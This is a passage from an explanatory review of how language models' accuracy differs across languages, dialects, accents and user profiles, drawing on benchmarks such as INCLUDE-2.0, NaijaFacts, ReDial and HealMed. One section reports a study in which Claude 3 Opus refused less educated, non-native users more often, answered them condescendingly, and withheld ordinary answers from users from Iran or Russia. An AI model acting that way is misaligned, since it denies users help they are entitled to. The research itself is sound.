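| All | 79.7 / 71.2 | 77.5 / 71.3 | 74.5 / 70.2 | 70.1 / 66.8 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 58.6 / 62.0 | 54.5 / 59.2 | 38.5 / 43.9 |

Every model had lower in-language accuracy on locally embedded questions than on widely documented ones. The average drop was 14.5 points for the four commercial models, which Romanou and colleagues call frontier models, and 14.4 for the open-weight ones. A model that answers questions about a country's major wars correctly may therefore do much worse on questions about its customs. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the drop partly follows from how they label questions, because they define locally embedded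 facts as those that are scarce in major English sources.

The instructions to the models named the country each question came from. Users often leave the country out, so accuracy on country-dependent questions is probably lower in everyday use.

Romanou and colleagues also warn against comparing accuracy between languages or countries, because each has its own exams, which differ in difficulty. If a model scores 90% in Dutch and 46% in Ga, a language of Ghana, the Ga questions may be harder, the model may be weaker in Ga, or both. The test instead supports comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on the same questions translated into English.

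### Weak language or missing knowledge

Each pair of questions has four possible results. If the model is right in both languages, it has the fact and can use it in either. If it is right only in English, it probably has the fact but handles the original language poorly. If it is right only in the original language, the fact may be easier to recall in that language, or the translation may have made the question faulty. If it is wrong in both, it probably lacks the fact, although a faulty answer key would give the same result.

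Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Of the widely documented and locally embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. The share was 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria, the highest among countries with many questions. The 23 models include small ones that often guess, so a strong model may still know some of these facts.

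To separate language from knowledge more carefully, they use the universal questions as a control. They take the questions that a model answered correctly in English and calculate the share it got wrong in the original language. They do this once for region-specific questions, meaning the other three types together, and once for universal questions. Then

Δ = share lost on region-specific questions − share lost on universal questions

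Qwen 3-32B lost 32.7% of its correct answers on region-specific questions and 26.9% on universal ones, so Δ is 5.8 points, the largest difference for any model. Most of the loss looks like general trouble with the language, since it also occurs in physics and arithmetic. The remaining 5.8 points may be regional knowledge that the model can access only in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 9.3% and 10.5% respectively, which gives no sign of such knowledge.

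The subtraction fully removes language difficulty only if both kinds of question are equally hard to read. Arithmetic may be easier to read than a paragraph of local law, and Δ would then still include some language difficulty.

All four frontier models did better on region-specific questions in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Most open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11.0 points. One explanation for the frontier models' result is that a model recalls a local fact more easily when the question is in the language of the texts it learned the fact from.

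Results on the universal questions suggest that this may not be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% on them in the original languages and 75.5% in English, though region should make no difference to a physics question. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.7 and 1.0 points higher in the original languages, and GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better in English. Gemini is unlikely to be better at physics in 91 other languages than in English. Machine translation probably damaged some of the questions, and people did not check all of the English versions. The largest subject in the test is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about spelling or grammar may make no sense once translated into English.

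If translation damaged every type of question equally, subtracting the advantage on universal questions from the advantage on locally embedded ones would remove its effect. This leaves 6.3 of 11.9 points for Gemini and 6.4 of 9.1 for GPT-5.5. These figures may still be too high, because the names of local foods and customs are harder to translate than physics terms. Du and colleagues found that machine translations are easier for models, but this does not settle whether the figures are too high, because they studied translation out of English. Human translations of a few hundred of the questions would give a better estimate.

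On average, switching to English would have helped with most of the open-weight models in this test but not with the frontier models. This is only tentative guidance for the Yoruba speaker deciding whether to ask in English, because the averages cover many languages and the test used GPT-5.5's translations, while she would write her own English.

### The same question about three countries

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separates language from knowledge by varying the country as well as the language. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. Each question has versions about Nigeria, the UK and the US, and each version exists in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, which gives 1,500 questions per model. The correct answers come from official statistics.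 The models answer in their own words, and another model marks the answers.

The table shows average accuracy for eight models, in percent.

| Country in the question | Asked in English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

Comparing countries in the same language shows the effect of knowledge, and comparing languages for the same country shows the effect of language. In English, the models were about 30 points less accurate on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the UK or US. Asking about Nigeria in Yoruba instead of English lowered accuracy by 9 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the bigger problem.

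That conclusion depends partly on measuring in points. The models answered so few questions about Nigeria correctly that they had few points to lose. Switching from English to Yoruba reduced their correct answers by 44% for Nigeria, 44% for the UK and 47% for the US. Switching from questions about the UK to questions about Nigeria reduced them by 59% in both languages. Knowledge still has the larger effect, but the two effects are much closer in percentage terms than in points, where they were 30 and 9.

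Results also varied widely between models. On UK and US questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did about as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, scoring between 6 points lower and 3 points higher. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two-thirds of their accuracy. No model scored above 31% on the Nigerian statistics in any language.

The researchers also asked the questions in the Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in every language, so trouble writing the answer was not the main cause of failure. The models still had to understand the questions in those languages, so the result does not rule out trouble with reading.

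The evidence on knowledge is narrower than it looks from the totals, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one report, Nigeria's 2024 health survey. The models got only 8.6% of those right. The test measures what a model remembers, so an assistant that can find the report online might do much better. Results also vary by the kind of fact. When the team asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries, it got 26.0% right on statistics but 95.8% on culture and 97.7% on politics. Afri-MCQA, an earlier test of everyday African culture, found that language was the main obstacle. Both findings can be true, because a language barrier matters most when the model knows the answer.

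Testers can also measure language ability with tests that require almost no factual knowledge. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) used pairs of sentences in 101 languages, one grammatical and one with a wrong word ending. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Chat-ready versions of six open-weight models averaged 94.5% accuracy in the seven languages with the most web text and 62.5% in the 36 with the least, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest group includes ancient languages such as Gothic, so its average overstates the problem for today's users.

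The score also depends on the test method. Llama 3 8B passed 79.2% of the pairs when scored by comparing probabilities, but only 57.3% when asked which sentence was correct. People use an assistant by asking it things, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience.

### What one score per language hides

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall in-language accuracy in INCLUDE-2.0 and came first in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model beat it in the remaining 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8.

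In some of these languages, it hardly matters to a user that another model outscored Gemini. In Turkish, GPT-5.5 scored 94.8% and Gemini 94.3%. In Oromo, an Ethiopian language, the small model Gemma 3-4B came first with 27.0% and Gemini scored 23.3%, but guessing would give 25%. It is more useful for an Oromo speaker to know that both scores are close to guessing than to know which model ranked first. In Maithili, spoken in India, the difference is large enough to affect which model a user chooses. Gemma 3-12B scored 47.1% and Gemini 37.1%, on 245 questions.

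Very low scores can also point to a fault in the test. Gemini scored 31.7% in Galician, a language spoken in Spain and closely related to Portuguese. A problem with the questions or the answer key seems at least as likely to explain that score as a real weakness in Galician.

Du and colleagues found a sharper split between models in Tamil. Eight of their 25 models were built on Qwen3.8, and these scored 13.6 to 17.8 points lower in Tamil than in English, while the other 17 scored 2.9 to 5.7 points lower. In German and Spanish, the two groups were nearly level. A deployer that chose a model from an English ranking would have had little warning of the large drops in Tamil.

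The models' confidence also fell only about half as much as their accuracy. Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the accepted answers were correct in English. With the same threshold in Tamil, 90% were correct, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled.

A score for a whole language can also hide differences between countries. Romanou and colleagues compared the accuracy of 22 models in Spanish and English on region-specific questions from 16 Spanish-speaking countries. On average, the models scored higher in Spanish by 2.3 points for Costa Rica, 1.4 for Cuba and 1.1 for Bolivia, but higher in English by 1.6 points for Uruguay and 4.4 for Panama. All five results differ significantly from the average Spanish advantage of 0.2 points, although the Panama figure is based on only 40 questions.

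These differences are modest, and they measure the benefit of asking in Spanish rather than accuracy. A Bolivian reader therefore cannot tell from them whether a model knows less about Bolivia than about Spain. Finding out would take a test designed like NaijaFacts, with the same questions asked about both countries.

### When nearly every answer is right

Translated tests become outdated quickly. In 2025, Xuan and colleagues reported gaps of up to 24.3 points between languages on MMLU-ProX, but newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) no longer consider MMMLU or Global MMLU challenging for frontier models. Developers still report scores on such tests.

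A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that strong and weak performers both score near the maximum. Suppose a language barrier cuts a model's odds of answering correctly to a third. On an easy test where the model scores 98% in English, the odds fall from 49 to 1 to about 16 to 1, and the score drops to 94%. On a harder test where it scores 70% in English, the same barrier lowers the score to 44%. The gap is 4 points on the easy test and 26 on the harder one, although the number of wrong answers nearly triples even on the easy test.

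Multiple choice shrinks the gap further, because a model can guess. If it knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among m options for the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ m

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that can answer 90% of the questions in English and 60% in Yoruba, and picks at random on the rest, scores 92.5% and 70%. The 30-point gap appears as 22.5 points. With the ten options in MMLU-ProX, it would appear as 27.

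When scores are close to 100%, a few faulty questions can also account for most of the gap between languages. After Peter and colleagues corrected MGSM, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 98.8% in all eleven languages, and each question was worth 0.4 points. High scores can distort statistical analysis too. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of translated maths problems, a quarter of the scores were above 90%. When the researchers removed those scores, an effect they had linked to model size shrank by roughly a quarter to a third.

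Picking an answer is also different from writing one. A model that chooses option B in a Yoruba medical exam has read some Yoruba and recalled a fact. To help the mother with the feverish child, it must write clear instructions in Yoruba, with the right dose and no missing "not". Skorobogat and colleagues examined the errors of one large Qwen model on INCLUDE, the smaller predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of the errors came from wrong facts rather than from misreading the question. A small gap on such a test is good evidence about recall, but the test doesn't measure how well the model writes.

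### Marking open-ended answers

Skorobogat and colleagues test how well a model writes in a language by having it translate an English text into that language, or through several in turn, and then back into English. A second model compares the result with the original and scores it for errors and omissions. The test uses 200 texts on eight routes. Leading open-weight models scored above 88 on routes through languages with plenty of digital text but below 50 through low-resource languages. Translators generally consider a score above 80 fit for use.

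Ranking six model versions by round-trip score gave almost the same order as users' ratings on LMArena, a site where people rate chatbots' replies, with a correlation of 0.94. Scores on the original INCLUDE had a correlation of −0.26 with those ratings. The comparison covered only six model versions and seven languages, all major ones such as French and Japanese, so it does not show that round trips predict what Yoruba speakers think of an assistant. A model could also write awkward Yoruba and still translate it back into good English.

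The method's advantage is that the marker only has to compare two English texts. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) used the same idea for 29 languages in *M-GATE*, a benchmark from the translation company RWS. They checked their panel of three model markers against professional annotators. Translation quality correlated closely with each language's share of web text. Models still did much worse in low-resource languages, but the difference was smaller for newer models.

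A model that marks Yoruba answers directly needs to be good at Yoruba. Burkert and colleagues also asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using sentences that linguists had chosen to be hard. The models accepted ungrammatical sentences more often than they rejected correct ones. A model with this bias would mark answers too generously, especially in the languages it is weakest in.

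*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used models as markers. In eight of them, nobody had compared the marks with human judgements or a trusted answer key. Others made the comparison only in English, where it was least needed. The survey cites a study of 25 languages in which models' marks were inconsistent, particularly in low-resource languages. In another study it cites, GPT-4 tended to give high marks where people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Newer models may mark better than GPT-4, but a provider would have to show this for each language.

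The effect on a gap is easy to calculate. Let a be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the marker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it also accepts. Then

measured score = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time in English and 60% in Yoruba, and the marker accepts every correct answer. If the marker also accepts 5% of the wrong answers in English and 30% in Yoruba, the measured scores are 90.5% and 72%, so the measured gap is 18.5 points rather than 30. If the marker instead rejected correct Yoruba answers because of unfamiliar phrasing, the measured gap would be too large.

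A marker needs less knowledge of the language when it is given the correct answer. In NaijaFacts, Claude Opus 5 compared each reply with an official answer, usually a number, so serious marking errors are less likely than with a page of medical advice. But Claude Opus 5 was the only marker and one of the eight models under test, and no human checked its marks.

Providers can correct for a generous marker if native speakers also mark a sample of the answers. The sample gives estimates of s and f, and rearranging the formula gives

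a = (measured score − f) ÷ (s − f)

With the Yoruba figures above, the corrected score is (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or 60%. The sample has to be fairly large. Of 200 Yoruba answers, about 80 would be wrong, enough to estimate f to within about ten percentage points. The corrected score could then be anywhere from about 53% to 65%.

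## Dialects, accents and the way a person writes

A provider can take its languages from a standard list, but there is no agreed list of the varieties within a language (its dialects, national standards and social forms). The *Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English*, a linguists' database, covers 77 varieties. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from the atlas, keeping 18 of these varieties as dialects and treating creoles and pidgins as separate languages. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) counts Colloquial Singaporean English as a dialect of English but also calls it a creole. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies only African American English, and acknowledges that it has no definite boundaries and that scholars disagree about what to call it.

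People also mix and switch between forms of a language. Bengali has a formal literary form and a colloquial one, and *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) notes that people often blend the two. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites research in which African Americans described changing how they spoke so that voice systems would recognise their speech. A provider's records may therefore contain little dialect partly because its product handles dialect badly.

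Those records are hard to sort by dialect in any case. Language-detection software usually returns a label such as "English", so messages from Lagos, Glasgow and Atlanta end up in one group. A language model can try to identify the dialect, but *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even strong models have trouble recognising and writing varieties such as Nigerian or Philippine English. On its test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.7 out of 1 and the small model Qwen3-8B about 0.3.

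Dialect text is also scarce. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open training collections, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English. Few ready-made test questions exist in dialect either, so researchers usually rewrite a standard test.

### Rules, models and speakers

The easiest way to rewrite a test in another dialect is to apply fixed grammatical rules, such as one that drops "is" from "she is happy". Multi-VALUE, a widely used tool, works this way. The results are repeatable, and testers know exactly what has changed. But rules capture grammar better than phrasing. In Lin and colleagues' study, a speaker reworded an instruction to "encode" an answer as "wrap it up", which no rule about verbs would produce.

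Language models can rewrite more freely. Lee and colleagues gave one model written instructions for applying a variety's features to each question, and had a second model check that the meaning had survived. People reviewed 200 rewrites that the second model had accepted and judged that about one in six had changed the meaning. In one published example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert".

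The rewriting model may also write the dialect poorly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models make grammatical mistakes and reinforce stereotypes when they write in it. A test that relies on such text partly measures how one model responds to another model's inaccurate, stereotyped version of the dialect.

Hiring dialect speakers to rewrite the questions avoids most of these faults but costs more. Lin and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions, using people with a computing background for the coding tasks. Other speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that no essential information was lost. But someone hired to rewrite a question in dialect may use more dialect than someone typing their own question. Messages that users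 wrote themselves would solve that problem, but they have no standard version for comparison and no answer key.

### Tests in varieties of English

Lin and colleagues' test, ReDial, draws on seven existing tests of coding, logic, maths and planning. They ran it in late 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The table shows the percentage of questions some of these models answered correctly in standard English and in African American English.

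| Model | All questions | Planning questions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 / 86.6 | 94.2 / 92.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 / 81.0 | 87.9 / 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 / 71.6 | 78.3 / 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 82.6 / 78.4 | 76.2 / 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 66.3 / 59.9 | 39.2 / 11.2 |

The drop was statistically significant for every model in the study except Llama 3-8B. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss came from the planning questions, which make up a fifth of the test. These questions are about how long a set of steps will take when some of them can happen at the same time. On the other three kinds of question, GPT-4o lost between 0.3 and 5.0 points.

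When GPT-4o was told to reason step by step, its loss on the dialect version of the planning questions fell from 47 points to 10. The loss was less than two points for o1, which reasons before it answers. Leading assistants now commonly do the same, so their gaps on such questions may be smaller. Lin and colleagues also told models to restate each question in standard English before answering. This generally raised scores on both versions, but scores on the dialect version were still below the original scores on the standard one, and the longer replies cost more.

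EnDive (Gupta and colleagues) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 tests into African American, Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Colloquial Singaporean English. Native speakers rated a sample of the rewrites highly for faithfulness and fluency. The results varied by test, although EnDive concludes that models consistently do worse in dialect. In African American English, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 81.7% to 54.8% on a test of what pronouns refer to, but only from 91.5% to 90.3% on yes-or-no reading questions. It did slightly better in dialect at judging whether film reviews were positive.

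DeepSeek-V3, using step-by-step reasoning, scored 86.5% on one coding test in dialect and 74.3% in standard English. Dialect is unlikely to make programming instructions that much clearer. Something in the set-up probably lowered the standard English score, and similar faults could have caused some of the large losses elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues covered far more varieties in Trans-EnV, with 18 dialects and 20 forms of learner English (ten first languages, each at two skill levels). They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Average accuracy in the dialects was 1.3 points lower than in standard American English on tests of knowledge and 4.7 points lower on tests of reasoning. Without WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses which of two options completes a sentence, the average loss on reasoning would also be about 1.3 points.

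In learner English, scores fell by an average of 10.9 points on knowledge and 22.6 on reasoning, but damaged questions probably explain much of the drop. On WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%, every model scored below 50% in every form of learner English. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 91.1% on the original questions.

The school maths results suggest the same problem. Six of the seven models averaged between 74.9% and 76.7% on the versions in basic learner English, compared with between 91.1% and 96.4% on the originals. Models of such different strength most likely scored about the same because roughly a quarter of the learner English versions lacked information needed to answer them.

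### Whether constructed dialect exaggerates the gap

One objection to all these tests is that real people do not write like this. Constructed text may garble the question, as the learner English in Trans-EnV seems to, or it may contain more dialect features than anyone would use in a message to an assistant. To make its test harder, EnDive discarded rewrites that stayed close to the standard text, so it may have too many dialect features. Messages with only a few may be common in practice.

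For African American English, however, models lost more accuracy on speakers' versions of the questions than on versions Lin and colleagues made by applying grammatical rules to the standard questions, even at the highest density of dialect features. The researchers also added typing errors to the standard questions until the text was as hard for the models to predict as the speakers' writing. The larger models still did better on the misspelled questions than on the speakers' versions.

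Rule-based tests therefore seem to understate the gap for this dialect, and tests that rely on a model's rewriting may too. In Trans-EnV, no model lost more than 1.1 points on school maths in African American English. But Trans-EnV used different models and questions from ReDial, and it remains unknown how much dialect people use when they write to an assistant of their own accord. To find out, a provider would need a sample of real messages, with the writers' consent, and people who could mark the answers.

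### Arabic and Bengali

Arabic speakers use a regional dialect in daily life, but Modern Standard Arabic, which they learn at school, has the most test material. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (November 2026) compares matched questions in the two forms. On a reading test, the model Jev 1.14.0 scored 2.8 points lower in Egyptian Arabic than in the standard form, and 8.6 points lower in Mesopotamian Arabic, the dialect group of Iraq. On another test, the average gap was 0.35 points, small enough to be chance. A single figure for "dialectal Arabic" would hide these differences between dialects and between tests.

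The gap between varieties can also be small when a model does poorly in both. On banking questions, the Arabic model Jais answered 20.4% correctly in standard Arabic and 16.6% in dialect. The gap is under four points, but both scores are too low for a bank to use the model, so readers need each variety's score as well as the gap.

Other work this year has found modest differences. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) reports that features of a less prestigious Arabic dialect slightly lowered models' exam scores, with drops similar to the 0.5% to 5% that earlier research found for English. It cautions that most models did poorly on the exams overall, which could hide difficulty with the dialect. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), most models chose the right answer more often when the dialogue was in standard Arabic than in dialect,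 but the gap was "not drastic".

Those tests mostly measure understanding. The dialogue study also tested translation into dialect, and some models, including Qwen3-8B, produced valid standard Arabic but no real dialect. A user who writes in dialect could therefore be understood but get a reply they find harder to read.

Models can handle the formal literary form of Bengali worse than the colloquial form, even though the formal one is more prestigious. Lia and Roy Dipta tested four small models that label text as positive or negative, using 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations. For one model, IndicBERT, the average mismatch between the two languages was 57% larger in the formal form than in the colloquial one. They attribute this to training data that comes mostly from recent web text, which is largely colloquial. These models are simple classifiers, not assistants, but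 the result is a reason to test formal varieties too.

### Less fluent English

Many people write to assistants in a second language, and their difficulties go beyond grammar. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used real requests for writing help that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots. A language model translated each request into English at several levels of skill, varying content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), each on a four-point scale. In September 2026 the researchers reported how 34 open-weight models responded to 5,000 of these prompts. Another model, which saw a good translation of the original request, rated the replies out of five.

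The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but they tended to mirror weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Raising a single aspect of the prompt by one level was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with about 0.21 points. Moving from the lowest level to the highest in the aspect with the largest effect would add about 0.42 points, twice the increase associated with the larger model.

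Poor English does not explain all of this. "Content" here means relevance and depth of ideas, so a prompt with a low content score may give the model less information about what the user wants. In a separate comparison of closely matched requests, better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies. A model, not learners, wrote the prompts, and the automatic ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, with a correlation of 0.55. The study looked only at first replies, and users can often repair a misunderstanding, though this takes extra time and effort.

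### When the model has a description of the user

An assistant may also answer the same question differently because of what it has been told about the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science or common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English fluency and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all since superseded.

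On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's losses were too small to distinguish from chance, while Claude's were significant. Country mattered less for highly educated users, although Claude did worse for those from Iran. Accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little education.

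Part of the problem was that Claude refused to answer less educated, non-native users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users. Claude also withheld answers from less educated users from Iran or Russia that it gave to others, on subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power.

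People seldom introduce themselves with a biography, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies a model wrote for them were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect. Their stronger argument that the findings are relevant to real use is that assistants now remember details from earlier conversations, so a model may have much of what a biography would contain without the user repeating it.

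Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in January 2026, but no one appears to have directly replicated it on newer models. The closest recent evidence is *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), which found that details of a user's identity changed Llama 3.3-70B's answers even when the model's internal knowledge was comparable.

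A replication would need to vary how the model learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared stating a characteristic with giving a name or supplying earlier messages. On one set of questions, the difference between users aged 35–54 and those over 55 reversed when the model saw earlier messages instead of a stated age. The 2024 results are therefore a good reason to repeat the test, but they are weak evidence of how today's assistants treat users.

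### Accents and voice assistants

When a user speaks, the system may also transcribe the question incorrectly. The standard measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. As Mojarad and Tang recount, the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases. This suggested that the main weakness was in how the systems processed sound.

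Error rates have since fallen a good deal, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine speech recognition models of different generations on recordings from mobile phones, and all nine made the most errors with Black speakers. The error rate for these speakers was 41.6% with the older Wav2Vec2, 10.2% with Whisper-large-v3 and 8.5% with a recent Qwen3 model.

Whether the gap between ethnic groups narrowed from Wav2Vec2 to the Whisper models depends on the measure. Wav2Vec2's error rate for the worst-served group was 1.58 times its rate for the best-served, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For the Whisper models, the ratio was between 3.13 and 4.04, but the difference for Whisper-large-v3 was about 7 or 8 points. A provider could use the same results to say that the gap had halved or doubled, so it should publish the error rate for each group.

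Mojarad and Tang looked for the source of the errors in 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly affected that word alone. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these two features did not consistently shrink. The recordings are also of natural speech, so the objection about constructed dialect does not apply, although they date from 1966 to 2019.

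Many voice assistants now process audio directly, and word error rate does not measure whether their answers are right. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, found that speech models handled dialect better when their underlying text models did. Improving speech recognition alone may therefore not close the performance gap between dialect and standard speech.

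Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tested models' answers as well as their speech recognition. They generated 120 short texts in 24 artificial voices, varying by gender, age and accent, and asked a comprehension question about each. They report that the voice affected the behaviour of two closed-source models even when the words were the same. The accents were General American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin, so the study cannot show whether current voice assistants answer Black Americans less accurately. Artificial accents may also be easier or harder to follow than real ones.

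## How the gap changes with subject and task

Recent tests suggest that how much worse a model does in Spanish than in English depends on what the user asks. In one test, the gap was 16 percentage points for one kind of election question and 2 points for another. A single score for Spanish is useful only if the gap is about the same for all questions.

### Voting rules in English and Spanish

That test comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put 200 questions about elections in ten US states to six models, in both languages, and collected 2,400 answers (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). 150 were ordinary questions about registering and voting, and the other 50 contained a false or misleading claim, for instance about voting machines. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini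 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, all with web search switched on.

| Share of answers | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Ordinary questions: outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |
| False claims: refuted | 91% | 89% |
| False claims: user directed to official sources | 81% | 69% |

The analysts compared answers to the ordinary questions with full answers compiled from official sources. They marked an answer incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Incomplete or unclear answers accounted for about 64% of the drop in Spanish. Refuting a false claim is easier because one clear sentence is enough. The gap was 12 points on the harder requirement of also directing the user to an official source. Part of the difference between the two kinds of question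 therefore comes from how much an answer had to include to pass.

The gap also varied among the ordinary questions. When asked whether the user could vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Across all the ordinary questions, GPT-5.5's rate of complete answers fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, while Muse Spark's fell from 61% to 38%. The overall drop was 16 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the English rate, though ISD's summary describes it as 16 percent.

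Voters in Ohio have the same deadlines whichever language they ask in, so a less complete answer in Spanish is a worse one. The cause is less clear. According to ISD, de la Fuente has pointed to the smaller number of sources available in Spanish. Web search may also play a part. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. ISD thinks the models probably hadn't searched the web for these answers. A benchmark that tests a model without web search would miss any such effect.

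ISD asked each question only once. It chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so error rates may be lower elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported on a test before the 2024 election that found incorrect information in more than half of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. The two tests scored answers differently, so comparing them does not show whether the gap has narrowed.

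### Exam questions, clinical notes and written advice

Medicine has the most detailed evidence on how the gap varies by task. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 test items in each of nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. The items include multiple-choice exam questions, pairs of statements whose logical relation the model has to identify, and questions that need a written answer.

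The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English and Zulu for the five commercial models on two of the nine question sets. MedQA has 75 exam questions per language. MedNLI has 150 pairs of clinical statements, and the model must classify the second statement in each pair as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither.

| Model | MedQA: English / Zulu | MedNLI: English / Zulu |
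|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 / 78.7 | 89.3 / 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0 / 74.7 | 91.3 / 81.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.7 / 92.0 | 90.7 / 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 / 88.0 | 85.3 / 79.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 / 92.0 | 91.3 / 76.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 lost 20 points in Zulu on the exam questions and about 5 on the clinical statements. Gemini 3 Flash lost about 3 points on the exam questions and about 15 on the clinical statements. One exam question is worth 1.3 points, so the smaller differences mean little, but the difference between Claude's two gaps is larger than chance would normally produce. A hospital choosing between these models for Zulu speakers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it used.

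The gaps are much smaller on average. Across all six multiple-choice and statement tests, the five commercial models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the three languages with less digital text (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) than in the other six. Grouping these three languages also hides large differences between them. Averaged over all 14 models in the study, the drop from English was 5.9 points in Thai, about the same as in Japanese, but 28.9 points in Zulu.

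Some of each gap may still come from the translations. The experts changed only 1.1% of the words in the Zulu machine translations, but the models' scores moved by an average of 5.8 points, some up and some down. Part of that movement is probably chance, because the tests are small.

Another model scored each written answer from 1 to 5. Across the ten models tested this way, the share of answers scoring below 3 rose from 10.3% in English to 59.7% in Zulu. Medical terminology was a problem in 64.2% of the Zulu answers, and 30.9% were in the wrong language or mixed languages. But the only two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored about as well in Zulu as in English, or slightly better.

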